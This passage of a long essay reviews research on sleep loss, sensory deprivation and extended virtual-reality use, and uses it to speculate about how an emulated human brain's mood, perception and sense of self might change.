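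Several later studies didn't find the same effect. Shermohammed, Kordyban and Somerville (2020), in *Examining the Causal Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Emotion Regulation*, scanned 34 people once after normal sleep and once after a night without sleep. Sleep loss didn't make the amygdala react more strongly to negative pictures than to neutral ones, and its overall activity was lower. *A combined fMRI and EMG study of emotional contagion* also found no increase in the amygdala's response to emotional faces after shortened sleep. In *Tired and out of control*, 24 hours awake didn't make people's behaviour more sensitive to threat.

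The largest study points slightly in the opposite direction. Schiel, Tamm and colleagues, in *Associations Between Sleep Health and Amygdala Reactivity to Negative Facial Expressions*, analysed brain scans of 25,758 people in Britain. They predicted that poor sleepers would have more reactive amygdalas, but people who usually slept for less than seven hours had less reactive ones. This exploratory result concerns people's usual sleep, so it can't show what sleep loss causes. The study also differs from Yoo's experiment in almost every detail. Still, with so many conflicting results, the 60 per cent figure is a poor basis for predicting how an emulation would feel.

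People can also still regulate their emotions after a sleepless night, at least when told to. Shermohammed and colleagues asked participants to make unpleasant pictures less upsetting by reinterpreting them, for example by imagining that help was on its way. On a scale from 1 to 5, this lowered negative feelings from 3.23 to 2.30 when people were rested and from 3.12 to 2.39 when they hadn't slept. The benefit was a little smaller without sleep, but the difference could have been due to chance.

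Tamm, Nilsonne and colleagues ran a similar experiment, limiting people to three hours' sleep (*Sleep restriction caused impaired emotional regulation without detectable brain activation changes*, 2019). Young adults then thought they were worse at controlling their reactions, but their brain scans showed no corresponding change. They may really have been worse, or they may have felt less competent because they were tired.

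Both experiments gave people clear instructions and a few seconds to follow them. A tired father whose child has just spilled paint on the carpet gets no reminder to look for a kinder interpretation. He might still be able to calm himself down but not bother, or not think to try until he has shouted. Palmer and colleagues left emotion regulation out of their analysis because too few studies separate it from the emotion itself.

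Tired people may instead get worse at telling what deserves a reaction. In Shermohammed and colleagues' experiment, rested people's hearts slowed when they saw negative pictures but not neutral ones. After a night without sleep, their hearts slowed for both. A sleep-deprived emulated person might react to an ordinary email from his boss as if it were bad news, and coworkers who had known the original might think he had become touchy.

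### Helping others and judging right from wrong

Sleep loss may also make people less willing to help others. In 2022, Ben Simon and colleagues reported three studies of this. In the first, 24 people rated their willingness to help in everyday situations lower after a night without sleep. In the second, people who kept records over several days were less willing to help after nights of poorer sleep. In the third, which covered more than three million charitable donations in the United States, donations fell by about 10 per cent after the clocks went forward in spring, when many people lose an hour in bed.

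The three studies together are more persuasive than any one alone, but the clock change also alters people's mornings and evenings in other ways, and the questionnaire in the first study measured only what people said they would do. The result does fit the loss of positive mood, because helping takes energy and people usually get some pleasure from it.

In an experiment by Killgore and colleagues (2007), 26 US service members judged moral dilemmas when rested and again after 53 hours awake. Some of the dilemmas involved directly harming one person to save others. Sleep loss slowed decisions on these emotional cases, but not on less personal moral cases or practical questions. Some participants also became more willing to accept actions that conflicted with their own moral beliefs. Participants who scored higher on emotional intelligence changed their answers less.

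Later tests have given mixed results. Tempesta and colleagues (2012) found little sign that one night without sleep changed students' moral decisions. Olsen and colleagues (2010) found that Norwegian officer cadets relied less on general principles and more on rules during several days of combat training with very little sleep. But combat training is also physically exhausting, so lost sleep may not have been the only cause.

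None of this is good evidence that sleep loss changes what people value. A nurse at the end of a double shift might ignore a stranger's request for directions and feel bad about it the next morning, because she still cares about being helpful. In the experiments on helping and moral dilemmas, researchers measured choices and willingness, but rarely asked people whether they stood by their answers after sleeping.

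An emulated woman who never slept would never be rested enough to look back on her behavior and disapprove of it. Her friends might reasonably conclude that she had become a less generous person. The only way to find out whether they were right might be to let her sleep and then ask her.

### How well people recover

People usually recover quickly from one bad night, but more slowly from many. Randy Gardner, an American teenager who stayed awake for about 11 days in 1964, slept for more than 14 hours afterwards and seemed largely normal within days. But he was young and healthy, and one case can't rule out subtle damage. In flies, the mitochondria of the neurons that control sleep recovered within a day after sleep loss and became larger than before.

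Belenky and colleagues (2003) gave people between three and nine hours in bed a night for a week, followed by three nights of eight hours. Afterwards, those who had been short of sleep still reacted more slowly than they had at the start. The model's estimated recovery time of one slightly longer night is therefore too short after a week of sleep loss, at least for attention. Palmer and colleagues didn't examine recovery sleep, so their results don't show how soon mood returns to normal.

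The longest controlled experiments on sleep loss last weeks. People with insomnia or night jobs may sleep too little for decades, but they differ from good sleepers in many other ways, and they all get some sleep. Nobody knows how well a mind would recover from ten years without sleep.

### Ways around sleep

Simulating sleep is the safest choice while the purpose of sleep is uncertain. The emulated brain would go through its ordinary sleep stages during a virtual night, with darkness and a fall in body temperature. The simulated glands would need to follow their daily rhythms.

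Sleep needn't take eight hours of real time. If an emulation could run a hundred times faster than a human brain, a full night's sleep would take less than five minutes. A business would benefit less from this, because the emulation would still spend a third of its life asleep at any speed, and the business would have to pay for that computing.

Removing an emulated person's feeling of tiredness, for example by blocking the simulated adenosine receptors, would be risky, as Van Dongen's experiment suggests. After a few days of short sleep, people's ratings of their own sleepiness rose only slightly, but their attention continued to decline, and they were largely unaware of how impaired they had become. An emulated person who felt no tiredness at all would be even worse at judging their own impairment. Programmers would have to test their attention and memory regularly, and ask somebody who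 knew the original person whether their temper had changed.

Removing the cause of tiredness would be better than removing the feeling. The flies with a harmless outlet for surplus electrons felt less pressure to sleep because one of the reasons for it had gone. An emulation might get the same benefit without any intervention. To deal with its synapses as well, programmers would have to weaken some connections and spare others, as Tononi and Cirelli think sleep does. Multiplying every connection by 0.82 would be easier, but the mouse measurements suggest that the brain is more selective, and uniform weakening could erase weak memories that a night's sleep would have kept.

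Another option is to stop the emulation when it gets tired and restart it from a copy saved in the morning. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines ems splitting off short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", that do a few hours' work and then end or retire, while the em they came from carries on. An employer could save a worker in an ideal state, such as just after a good holiday, and start a new copy from that saved state for every job.

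Restarting a copy from its morning state would work well for short tasks because its sleep pressure would stay low. In the two-process model, a copy that starts at a sleep pressure of 0.09 and works for two hours reaches only about 0.19. Someone doing the same task at the end of an ordinary day would start at more than 0.5. Restarting would also remove any imbalance in the copy's synapses, because they would return to their morning state.

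It would lose the day's memories for the same reason. That might not matter to a plumber who had spent two hours unblocking a drain, as long as he left a note about the work. It would be a serious loss for somebody who had started to learn Italian or made up with her sister. Nobody knows how to add one copy's memories to another, so she could keep hers only by continuing from the tired version, which would eventually bring back the problem of sleep.

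Restarting could also preserve a passing mood. If the saved copy was worried about a medical test, every new copy would begin the day worried about it, even years after the result had come back. A cheerful copy would be more pleasant for itself and its colleagues, but it would never learn from yesterday's quarrel, and after a thousand restarts it would still be the same person it was when it was saved.

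## What happens to a brain cut off from the senses

If programmers ran a copied brain without a simulated body or world, no sights, sounds or touch would reach it. According to an article in The Conversation, such an emulation would go insane. The article cites experiments from the 1950s in which students had little to see, hear or touch. Most supposedly gave up after two or three days, hallucinating and unable to think straight.

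Those students still ate, slept and felt their own hearts beat, so they are a poor guide to a brain that receives no sensory input. The closest human case is a patient who has had part of the cortex surgically disconnected. The isolated tissue behaves much as it would in deep sleep and shows no obvious sign of madness.

### Students in a cubicle

The experiments began in 1951 at McGill University in Montreal, under the psychologist Donald Hebb, and Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first results in 1954. *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955) describes a later round under almost the same conditions. Thirteen male students lay on comfortable beds in small cubicles. Most wore a translucent mask that let in light but no shapes, though two spent nearly the whole time in darkness. Cotton gloves and long cardboard cuffs limited touch, and the hum of fans covered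 most other sounds. The students earned $20 a day and agreed to stay three to six days, but they could leave at any time.

Nine of the 13 hallucinated, starting after about 31 hours on average. They typically saw lines or patches of light first, then patterns like wallpaper, and sometimes objects or whole scenes. They had little control over what appeared. When the researchers asked one student to see a bottle of beer, he saw an empty bottle upside down.

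Hallucinating didn't necessarily make people leave. Doane lists 18 earlier participants who hallucinated, and ten of them stayed for more than three days. Stays among the 18 ranged from 30 to 135 hours.

Some of the effects were emotional. *The pathology of boredom* (Heron, 1957) reports childish emotional responses. Zubek's 1972 review of the field, *Efectos conductuales y fisiologicos de la privacion senso-perceptiva prolongada*, adds that the McGill students lost their tempers over trifles and sometimes brooded over imaginary injustices. This looks like a failure of emotion regulation, but it seems to have been temporary. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* mentions that the students had headaches and trouble studying after they came out, sometimes for a day.

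Some students heard one-sided evidence for ghosts and clairvoyance during their isolation and came out believing in such things more than before. This change lasted longer than the other effects and was still there two weeks later. In later experiments elsewhere, isolated people who heard favourable propaganda about Turks came to think better of them, especially if they had scored lower on intelligence tests. An emulated person with only one voice to listen to might be similarly easy to persuade. If so, whoever controlled that voice could affect the person's opinions more than the isolation itself did.

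### Darkness or meaningless light

John Zubek's laboratory at the University of Manitoba isolated people for up to 14 days. He distinguished isolation in darkness and silence from the McGill method, which used unpatterned light and steady noise.

A week of light and noise generally did more harm than a week of darkness and silence. It made people worse at arithmetic, abstract reasoning and finding words, while darkness and silence only gave them trouble remembering and recognizing nonsense syllables. *Electroencephalographic Changes after Prolonged Sensory and Perceptual Deprivation* (Zubek and Welch, 1963) also found that a week of light and noise slowed brain waves at the back of the head more than a week of darkness and silence did. Doane had seen a similar difference in five hallucinating students. When he put them in the dark, their visions became more vivid for a few minutes, but within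 two hours three of them had stopped hallucinating.

This is another reason to think a signal stuck at a constant value can be worse than a missing one. If programmers hadn't finished an emulation's visual world, it might be kinder to show the emulation a black screen than a grey one.

In McGill's most dramatic finding, students saw walls bulge and objects change size when they took off their masks. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce this. Zubek didn't find it even after 14 days of isolation, and he had no good explanation for the difference.

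How many people hallucinate depends on the definition. In a study of 71 people who spent three days in sensory deprivation, 74 per cent reported seeing lights, shapes or objects. Only 23 per cent saw things they couldn't control, and only 2 per cent met the strictest definition by also taking them for real, at least at first. "Insane" is therefore the wrong word for most of these people.

### How much came from expectation and confinement

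Early studies often had no proper comparison group. Myers, Murphy and colleagues fixed this in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (1966), using money and volunteers from the US Army. They randomly assigned 176 soldiers to spend four days alone in dark, soundproof rooms, and an equal number to live almost normally on the base. More than a third of the isolated men asked to leave early. Afterwards, only half of the isolated men would have volunteered again, compared with seven out of eight in the other group.

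The isolated men were bored and increasingly restless, lost track of time and had unrealistic fears. They did worse on complex mental tasks but better on simple ones, such as listening for a signal. They also saw things in the dark during their four days of isolation, but men from the comparison group saw things just as often and just as vividly after only a short time in a dark room.

Very few of the isolated men missed smoking, although many had worried about it beforehand. The researchers thought this was because the usual reminders to smoke were missing. An emulated smoker might likewise lose the craving in an unfamiliar virtual world, but this would not show that the person had acquired new values.

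Expectation alone can produce some symptoms of sensory deprivation. In 1964, the psychologists Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put 20 men, one at a time, in an ordinary lit room that deprived them of little sensation, for four hours each. Half of them first signed a release form and saw a "panic button" and a tray of emergency drugs. These men reported more of the classic symptoms than the others did.

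But expectation can't easily explain the first McGill hallucinations, because they surprised both the students and the researchers. Confinement can't fully explain them either. Doane had four more students wear the mask while they walked around, talked and listened to the radio. Two of them hallucinated, one for the first time while out on a walk. This suggests that losing sight of shapes may be enough to cause hallucinations, though the sample was very small.

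Confinement probably explains more of the restlessness and poor thinking. *Changes in Critical Flicker Frequency During One Week of Binocular Deprivation* (Harper, 1973) summarizes later research in which either physical confinement or sensory restriction could produce many of the classic effects. Being alone mattered relatively little. Zubek also found that exercise during isolation reduced the mental impairment.

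In their emulation roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom warn of intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days, citing a 1966 experiment in which Zubek and MacNeill kept people immobile. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an emulation needs a body it can move than that it needs a rich world to look at. The volunteers also knew they could leave and roughly when the experiment would end. An emulated person might know neither, which would probably make the same conditions much harder to bear.

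### An hour in a flotation tank

Some people pay for sensory deprivation in modern flotation tanks, where they lie in the dark in skin-temperature water salty enough that they float without effort. Sessions usually last about an hour. In an earlier version that Zubek describes, people wore a mask under water and had to keep completely still, and nobody could bear it for more than about eight hours.

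In 2018, Feinstein and colleagues compared a 90-minute float with watching a nature film in 31 people unusually afraid of the physical symptoms of anxiety. Floating lowered their anxiety, muscle tension and blood pressure more than the film did. It also made them more aware of their heartbeat and breathing, which one might have expected to frighten them. In 2024, Garland and colleagues reported a trial in which 75 people with anxiety and depression had six sessions in a flotation pool or in a reclining chair in a quiet, dim room. Most finished the course and none had a serious adverse event, but the trial tested whether floating was safe, not whether it was an effective treatment.

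Floating can also change how people experience their bodies. Hruby and colleagues (2024) found that people felt the boundary between their bodies and their surroundings fade more when they floated for an hour than when they lay on a bed.

These results make it hard to argue that a lack of outside signals is distressing in itself. But the participants chose to float, expected to relax and got out after about an hour, whereas the McGill students typically took more than a day to start hallucinating. Floating also makes signals from inside the body easier to notice. If part of the calm comes from feeling a slow heartbeat and steady breathing, an emulation without a simulated heart or lungs wouldn't get that benefit.

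### Cortex with no connections

Hemispherotomy is an operation for severe epilepsy, usually in children. Surgeons cut the connections between a damaged part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, and the rest of the brain, but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply intact. The other hemisphere keeps the patient conscious, and many patients walk, talk and go to school. The isolated cortex can't move anything, and it receives no signals from outside except, in some patients, smell.

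Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded the brain waves of ten awake children before surgery and again 7 to 35 months afterwards. After surgery, the isolated cortex in all ten produced stronger slow waves of fewer than two cycles a second.

The researchers also measured how quickly the power of the brain waves falls as their frequency rises:

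power = constant × frequency^exponent

If the exponent is −2, waves at 10 cycles a second have a hundredth of the power of waves at 1 cycle a second. If it is −3, they have a thousandth, so slow waves dominate much more. In 44 healthy children, the exponent became more negative as sleep deepened. The isolated cortex had values between those of the second stage of non-REM sleep and the third, which is the deepest. The connected hemisphere had values typical of waking.

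The connected hemisphere had also lost its links with the isolated tissue, but its waves didn't slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore think the isolated tissue's waves slowed mainly because it had lost signals from deeper structures, such as the thalamus and brainstem. In ordinary sleep, slow waves appear when the brainstem supplies the cortex with less of the neuromodulators that keep it awake.

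The isolated cortex wasn't exactly asleep, though. Its waves were smaller and slower than those of normal deep sleep, and it had no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus. The tissue had also been diseased, and its waves were already a little slow before surgery.

### Why a sleeping cortex can keep its networks

Brain scans seem at first to point the other way. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people who had undergone hemispherotomy. They studied the default-mode network, a group of regions that become more active together when people daydream or remember. In 18 people, the network on the isolated side was too damaged to analyse. In the other eight, activity in its front and back still rose and fell together, much as in healthy people. One of the eight had the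 operation as a baby, 16 years earlier.

The two results are compatible because the methods measure different things on different timescales. The scanner took an image about every 2.5 seconds, and the researchers kept only fluctuations with cycles of roughly 12 to 110 seconds. A slow wave lasts about a second. Two regions can therefore rise and fall in activity together over half a minute while neurons in both keep falling silent every second or so.

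The scans show which regions' activity still fluctuates together, but not whether anyone is daydreaming. Colombo and colleagues point out that the default-mode network can also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Because scanners detect changes in blood oxygen, shared blood vessels can make unconnected regions appear connected. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues found an apparent link between one child's isolated cortex and the cerebellum, which they attributed to blood flow.

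Bauer and colleagues don't claim that the isolated hemispheres were conscious. They call the network necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Even "necessary" may be too strong, since psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network during vivid experiences. Normally, the network becomes less active as other regions become more active, and vice versa. Bauer and colleagues found that the isolated hemispheres had lost much of this opposition. They suggest that any consciousness there would probably be reduced.

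Brain waves are a better guide to whether cortex is awake, but they also can't show for certain whether it has any experience. People woken from non-REM sleep often report a dream or a vague sense of having had one, and some people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Isolated cortex therefore probably has little or no experience, but nobody can yet rule out something like a dream.

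### A whole brain with no input

An emulation of a whole brain would differ from every one of these cases:

| Situation | What no longer arrives | What the brain tissue still has | Longest time studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, gloves and steady noise | Shapes, most speech, much of touch | Light, noise and signals from inside the body | 14 days |
| Flotation tank | Light, most sound, much of touch | Signals from inside the body | Usually an hour or so at a time |
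| Isolated hemisphere | Nearly all signals, including those from the thalamus and brainstem | A blood supply and sometimes smell | 16 years |
| Whole-brain emulation with no input | All signals from the senses and the body | Its own thalamus and brainstem | Never tried |

Experiments on cats help to show that staying awake depends more on part of the brainstem than on sensory input. In the 1930s, the physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through cats' brainstems at the level of the midbrain. Only sight and smell could still reach the brain above the cut, and it fell into a state like deep sleep. Bremer blamed the loss of sensation. In the late 1950s, Batini and colleagues made the cut slightly lower, in the middle of the pons. These cats also had only sight and smell left, but the extra slice of brainstem above the cut kept their brain waves in a waking pattern most of the time.

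A faithful emulation of the whole brain would therefore probably wake up at least some of the time, even with no input, but an emulation of the cortex alone probably wouldn't. A whole-brain model that left out neuromodulators, as most brain models still do, might not wake either, because its brainstem would have no way to rouse the cortex. Programmers could check for this failure by measuring the emulation's slow waves, though they couldn't be certain that an emulation that hadn't woken felt nothing.

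If the emulation did wake up, its first problem would probably be confusion or distress rather than a subtly different personality. It might well feel a body that wasn't there. Doane cites a survey of 1,576 amputations in which nearly 93 per cent of patients still felt the missing part, sometimes painfully. The emulation would also lack the signals from the heart, lungs and blood vessels that every volunteer still had, and its brain might treat the absence of some of these signals as an emergency. With nothing to see or hear, it might be unable to tell waking from dreaming.

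Healthy young volunteers mostly recovered quickly, but people who might one day have their brains copied could fare worse. Doane describes reports of elderly patients who became delirious within a few nights of eye surgery, while their eyes were bandaged. Their age, illness and unfamiliar surroundings may have contributed, but an old or dying person who agreed to a scan could have the same disadvantages.

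A change of personality seems more likely when an emulation gets some input but not enough. It would be awake and able to form habits, which the missing signals could influence for years. Harper reports that people who went without sight for a week became more sensitive to touch, sound, smell and taste, and stayed that way for several days after they could see again. An emulated woman with poor simulated vision might likewise start to flinch at noises that had never bothered her. Her family might think she had become a nervous person, even though better simulated eyes could be all she needed.

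## What long stays in virtual reality do to mood and the sense of self

A person wearing a virtual-reality (VR) headset sees and hears artificial surroundings, as an emulated person would. But the wearer still has a real heartbeat and real hormones, feels the chair and the floor, and gets sleepy at night. Long stays in VR can therefore show how people cope with artificial surroundings, but little about how they would cope with an artificial body. Wearers can also take the headset off, and nearly all do so within hours.

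### The longest stays so far

In 2014 the computer scientists Frank Steinicke and Gerd Bruder reported on a man who spent 24 hours in VR, with short breaks. As *Hold Tight* (2024) recounts, he worked, ate, slept and entertained himself there. At times he wasn't sure whether he was in the virtual world or the real one. In *12 Hours in Virtual Reality*, Nordahl, Nilsson and colleagues had two people use commercial VR programs for 12 hours and measured their motion sickness every hour.

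The artist Thorsten Wiedemann stayed in VR for 48 hours in January 2016 as a performance. He told Motherboard that he had two panic attacks, the second after about 26 hours. The Independent's *Man spends 48 hours immersed in virtual reality in artistic experiment* adds that he came fairly close to giving up. He has a panic attack every couple of years in ordinary life, so VR may not have been the cause. These three experiments involved only four people and had no comparison group.

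The longest controlled study, *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2022), had 16 university staff do their own jobs for five eight-hour days in a headset and five at a desk. Half started with the VR week. The researchers matched the size and resolution of the real and virtual screens, and participants used the same keyboard in both weeks.

| Average rating | At a desk | In VR |
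|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 34.4 | 46.5 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 3.49 |
| Comfort (1 to 7) | 5.31 | 4.25 |
| Anxiety | 2.42 | 5.30 |
| Negative mood | 11.1 | 12.0 |
| Motion sickness and similar symptoms | 9.2 | 34.3 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The paper's summary gives the rise in anxiety as 19 per cent, but the averages imply that anxiety more than doubled. Positive mood and heart rate didn't differ significantly, though the heart-rate analysis covered only ten people. For the comfort rating, which the researchers call "wellbeing", people rated how comfortable they had been over the past two hours, not how happy they were. Before they started work each day, they were about equally comfortable in both weeks.

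Two more people quit on their first day in VR. One was prone to migraines and got one from the weight of the headset. The other became anxious, nauseated and disoriented after about two hours. The averages exclude both people, so they probably understate how unpleasant a week in VR would be for people in general.

A week after the VR sessions, most participants reported no major after-effects. One woman said that over the weekend she had sometimes felt as if she were still wearing the headset.

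Later research covers longer periods but is less controlled. In *Long-Term Experiences From Working with Extended Reality in the Wild*, Biener, Winston and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had used an Apple Vision Pro headset regularly for at least six months. Four wore it for five or more hours every day. Six had grown used to the weight and discomfort, and nine said they didn't feel isolated. The participants were enthusiasts who had chosen the headset and kept using it, and they often set it to show the real room around them. The interviews were about work, so they don't show whether anyone's temperament changed.

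### Faults of the headset and effects of virtual life

Much of what people disliked about the VR week came from the equipment. Eleven of the 16 complained about comfort or asked for more of it, mostly because the headset was heavy and pressed on their faces. An emulated person wouldn't be wearing one, so many of these complaints wouldn't apply:

| Complaint | Likely cause | Would an emulated person have it? |
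|---|---|---|
| Headache, stiff neck, sore face | The headset's weight and pressure | No |
| Tired or dry eyes | A screen close to the eyes | Probably not, because no real eyes would be looking at a screen |
| Nausea and dizziness | The eyes see movement that the inner ear doesn't feel | Only if the simulated senses disagree |
| Unease about who is nearby | The wearer can't see the real room | Possibly, about whoever controls the computer |

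Nausea is the most useful of these for thinking about emulation, because it comes from a mismatch between the senses and not from the headset itself. De Pisapia, Polo and Signorelli (2026), in *Immersive Virtual Reality Gameplay Alters Embodiment, Time Perception, and States of Consciousness*, had students play the same 35 minutes of a video game in one of three ways. Of the 37 who started in an ordinary headset, 11 stopped because they felt sick, compared with five of the 31 who also had a treadmill that let them walk through the game. The gap could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that real walking reduces the conflict between what people see and what they feel.

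Motion sickness from VR usually passes quickly. In *Exergaming With Beat Saber*, symptoms were back to normal 40 minutes after people left VR, whether they had played for 10 minutes or 50. *Can Simulator Sickness Be Avoided?* describes an experiment with 20 men in which headaches, dizziness and drowsiness lasted up to four hours. An emulated person with a badly simulated inner ear would get no such recovery time, and feeling seasick for a month would likely make them bad-tempered.

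Other reactions in the VR week had more to do with being shut off from the office. Nine participants said this helped them concentrate, but three found it "a bit scary" that they couldn't see whether anyone was there. The same virtual surroundings might therefore suit one emulated person and make another nervous.

The VR week hardly tested virtual life, though. Participants spent it looking at a single virtual screen, with no virtual colleagues and nowhere to go, so the results mostly show the effects of doing ordinary office work with worse equipment.

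### Feeling unreal after taking off the headset

Some people feel odd after using VR in a way that nausea doesn't explain. Their hands may not quite seem like their own, or the street outside may look like a film set. Psychologists call the feeling of being detached from oneself depersonalization, and the feeling that the world is unreal derealization. Many healthy people have these feelings briefly when exhausted or frightened. They are considered a disorder when they persist or keep coming back and cause distress.

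Researchers measure feelings of depersonalization and derealization with questionnaires such as the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale. Dolan (2022), in *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization*, describes a trial by Peckmann and colleagues in which 80 healthy people played the fantasy game Skyrim for half an hour, either in a headset or on an ordinary screen. The players filled in the questionnaire before playing, right afterwards, a day later and a week later. Symptoms rose in both groups right after the game, but more in the headset group. The symptoms stayed below the level that would concern a doctor and were no longer evident the next day.

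De Pisapia and colleagues used a different questionnaire, which includes a pleasant form of depersonalization. Students who had played in a headset scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher for this kind of depersonalization than those who had used a desktop computer, so the average headset player scored higher than roughly 79 per cent of desktop players. That is a large difference, but the two groups' overall scores for altered consciousness didn't differ significantly. The students also filled in the questionnaire only once, after playing, and the analysis left out everyone who had stopped because of sickness.

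We can learn little from half an hour in virtual reality about the effects of months of use. Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann (2023), in *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications*, surveyed 754 VR users and found no linear relationship between their hours of use over the past six months and their symptoms of detachment from themselves or their surroundings. Symptoms were more common among younger women, newer users, people who had longer sessions, and people who felt more strongly that their virtual body was their own.

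The result for newer users might mean that people adapt, or that those who felt worst gave up VR before becoming experienced users. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate these explanations. *Body-technology interfaces* proposes the name "virtual depersonalization disorder" for cases in which people's real bodies still feel foreign after long or intense use of a virtual one, but this isn't an established diagnosis.

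Conflicting signals are a plausible cause of these feelings. In *Presence Is Reality*, Singleton and Fotopoulou (2026) argue that the brain uses the same processes to make virtual and real rooms feel real. They describe a theory, similar to Seth and Barrett's account of emotion, that surroundings feel less real when the brain's predictions about the outside world and the body are far off. They also cite evidence that mismatched sights and sounds in VR can make things seem unreal. In *Out-of-body experience in virtual reality induces acute dissociation*, 25 healthy people wore headsets that let them watch themselves through a video camera, and felt detached as a result.

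If this theory is right, an emulated person might feel unreal for as long as signals from the simulated heart or inner ear didn't match what the brain expected. The VR trials can't show whether the feeling would fade. Their participants felt odd after returning to the real world, but an emulated person could compare the virtual world only with memories of the real one. Those memories would be freshest on the first day, so the virtual world might feel strangest then.

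### How a virtual body comes to feel like one's own

People can quickly accept an artificial body part as their own. In the rubber hand illusion, which Botvinick and Cohen described in 1998, a person's real hand is hidden behind a screen while a rubber hand lies in view. An experimenter strokes both hands with paintbrushes at the same time. Many people soon feel the touch on the rubber hand and feel that the hand is theirs. The illusion is much weaker when the strokes are out of sync.

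One explanation uses the same weighted average as the earlier example of the emulated woman's heart rate. The brain locates the hand by sight and by the sense of limb position. When the brush strokes match, it treats both sources as being about one hand and combines them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rubber hand lies 15 centimetres from the real one, and that the brain gives the felt position a reliability of 4 and the seen position a reliability of 1. The estimated position is then (0 × 4 + 15 × 1) ÷ 5, or 3 centimetres from the real hand towards the rubber one. In experiments, people asked to point to their hidden hand tend to point too far towards the rubber one.

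The illusion also works with whole virtual bodies. Someone wearing a headset looks down and sees a body, or avatar, that moves exactly as they do. According to *Construction of a Validated Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire* (2019), the feeling of owning a virtual body takes from about 10 seconds to 30 minutes to appear. *Effect of unilaterally manipulating the step length of an embodied avatar* separates this feeling from the related feelings of controlling the body and being located inside it. People have felt they owned avatars of a different size, sex or ethnicity from their own, and even ones with an impossibly long arm.

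In a 2009 experiment by Shimada and colleagues, the rubber hand illusion weakened noticeably when people saw the touch more than about 300 milliseconds after they felt it. For a simulated hand, as for a simulated heart, responding on time may therefore matter more than fine detail.

People can find a virtual body upsetting even when it feels like their own. *Virtual Humans in Virtual Reality Mental Health Research* reviews several studies in which people given a larger virtual body became more anxious and more dissatisfied with themselves, though one study found that the avatar's weight didn't necessarily matter. The University of Toronto's *Larger than life* (2026) reports that people perceive their bodies as larger in VR than in the physical world, and that the effect continues after they take off the headset. An emulated woman whose simulated body matched her measurements might still feel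 that she had put on weight.

The attachment may also grow with use. Chen, Bellucci and Jacucci (2026), in *Usage Matters*, surveyed 295 users of VR programs in which people meet as avatars. Those who used the programs more often and in longer sessions felt more strongly that the avatar was an extension of themselves. But people who easily become attached to their avatars may use VR more for that reason, and only 1 per cent of the sample used it every day.

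### When people act like their avatars

An avatar's appearance can also change how people behave, which Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson named the Proteus effect. In their 2007 experiments, people with attractive avatars stood closer to a stranger and shared more about themselves, while people with tall avatars bargained harder over money. In a later experiment, people who had just used a tall avatar also bargained harder face to face. Yee and Bailenson thought this happened because people infer what they are like from how they look.

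People tend to conform to their avatars, but the effect is fairly small. *Avatar characteristics induce users' behavioral conformity with small-to-medium effect sizes* (2019) pooled 46 experiments and found an effect size between 0.22 and 0.26. If this is read as a correlation, the avatar accounted for about 5 to 7 per cent of the differences in how people behaved or what attitudes they expressed.

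Some attempts to produce the effect have failed. Kocur, Mayer and colleagues (2023), in *The Absence of Athletic Avatars' Effects on Physiological and Perceptual Responses*, had people cycle in VR with avatars of different builds. An athletic avatar did not change how their bodies responded or how hard the exercise felt. Avatars may change how people treat strangers more easily than how tired they feel.

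Most of these experiments measure behaviour during a single session or just after it, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. An emulated person would never take the avatar off. The novelty might wear off within a week, or the person might get used to being bolder and find that boldness worked. Other people would also react to the new body. If a short man became a tall emulation and his colleagues began to defer to him, he could grow more confident for reasons that had nothing to do with how he saw himself.

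### Whether any change in attitudes lasts

A few experiments have found changes in attitudes that outlast a session. In 2016 Banakou and colleagues reported that white women who had spent time in a Black virtual body showed less racial bias on a test a week later. The test measures how quickly people pair faces with pleasant and unpleasant words, which is very different from measuring what they would stand up for. In 2020 the team ran another experiment with virtual passers-by, and the result depended on how the passers-by behaved. When they were unpleasant, women in a Black body showed more bias than women in a white one.

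Herrera and colleagues (2018) compared a VR experience of losing one's home with a written version of the same story. Afterwards, 82 per cent of the VR group signed a petition for affordable housing, compared with 67 per cent of the readers. The VR group's attitudes to homeless people also stayed more positive over the next eight weeks. Signing a petition is a small public commitment, so this result comes closer to a change in values. But the VR experience was designed to win sympathy for homeless people. The study therefore shows that a persuasive story can work better in VR, not that living in VR changes what people care about.

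Therapists also use VR to treat phobias and trauma by letting patients safely face what frightens them. When the treatment works, the patient's emotional reaction changes for longer than a mood lasts. The change is generally one the patient wanted, so their values probably haven't changed.

Frightening events in VR seem to have less lasting effects than real ones. Singleton and Fotopoulou note that virtual events can set off similar bodily reactions, but that there is little evidence that they cause lasting problems such as post-traumatic stress disorder. They conclude that knowing the events are virtual must limit their impact. An emulated person might not have this protection. If they lived in a virtual town and a fire destroyed their house there, they would actually have lost it, unless a programmer restored it.

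Nobody seems to have measured people's personality traits or values before and after months of heavy VR use and compared the changes with those in similar people who stayed out of VR. The Vision Pro users would have suited such a study, but the researchers met them only after they had owned the headset for months.

### Madary and Metzinger's warnings

The philosophers Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger set out the best-known warnings about these effects in *Real Virtuality* (2016), a proposed code of ethics for VR. They argued that VR differs from earlier media because it can make a person identify with another body. They warned that VR might keep influencing people after they left it, that people might neglect their real bodies and relationships, and that long immersion might bring on depersonalization. They wanted researchers to study users over long periods and to tell volunteers that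 the effects could last.

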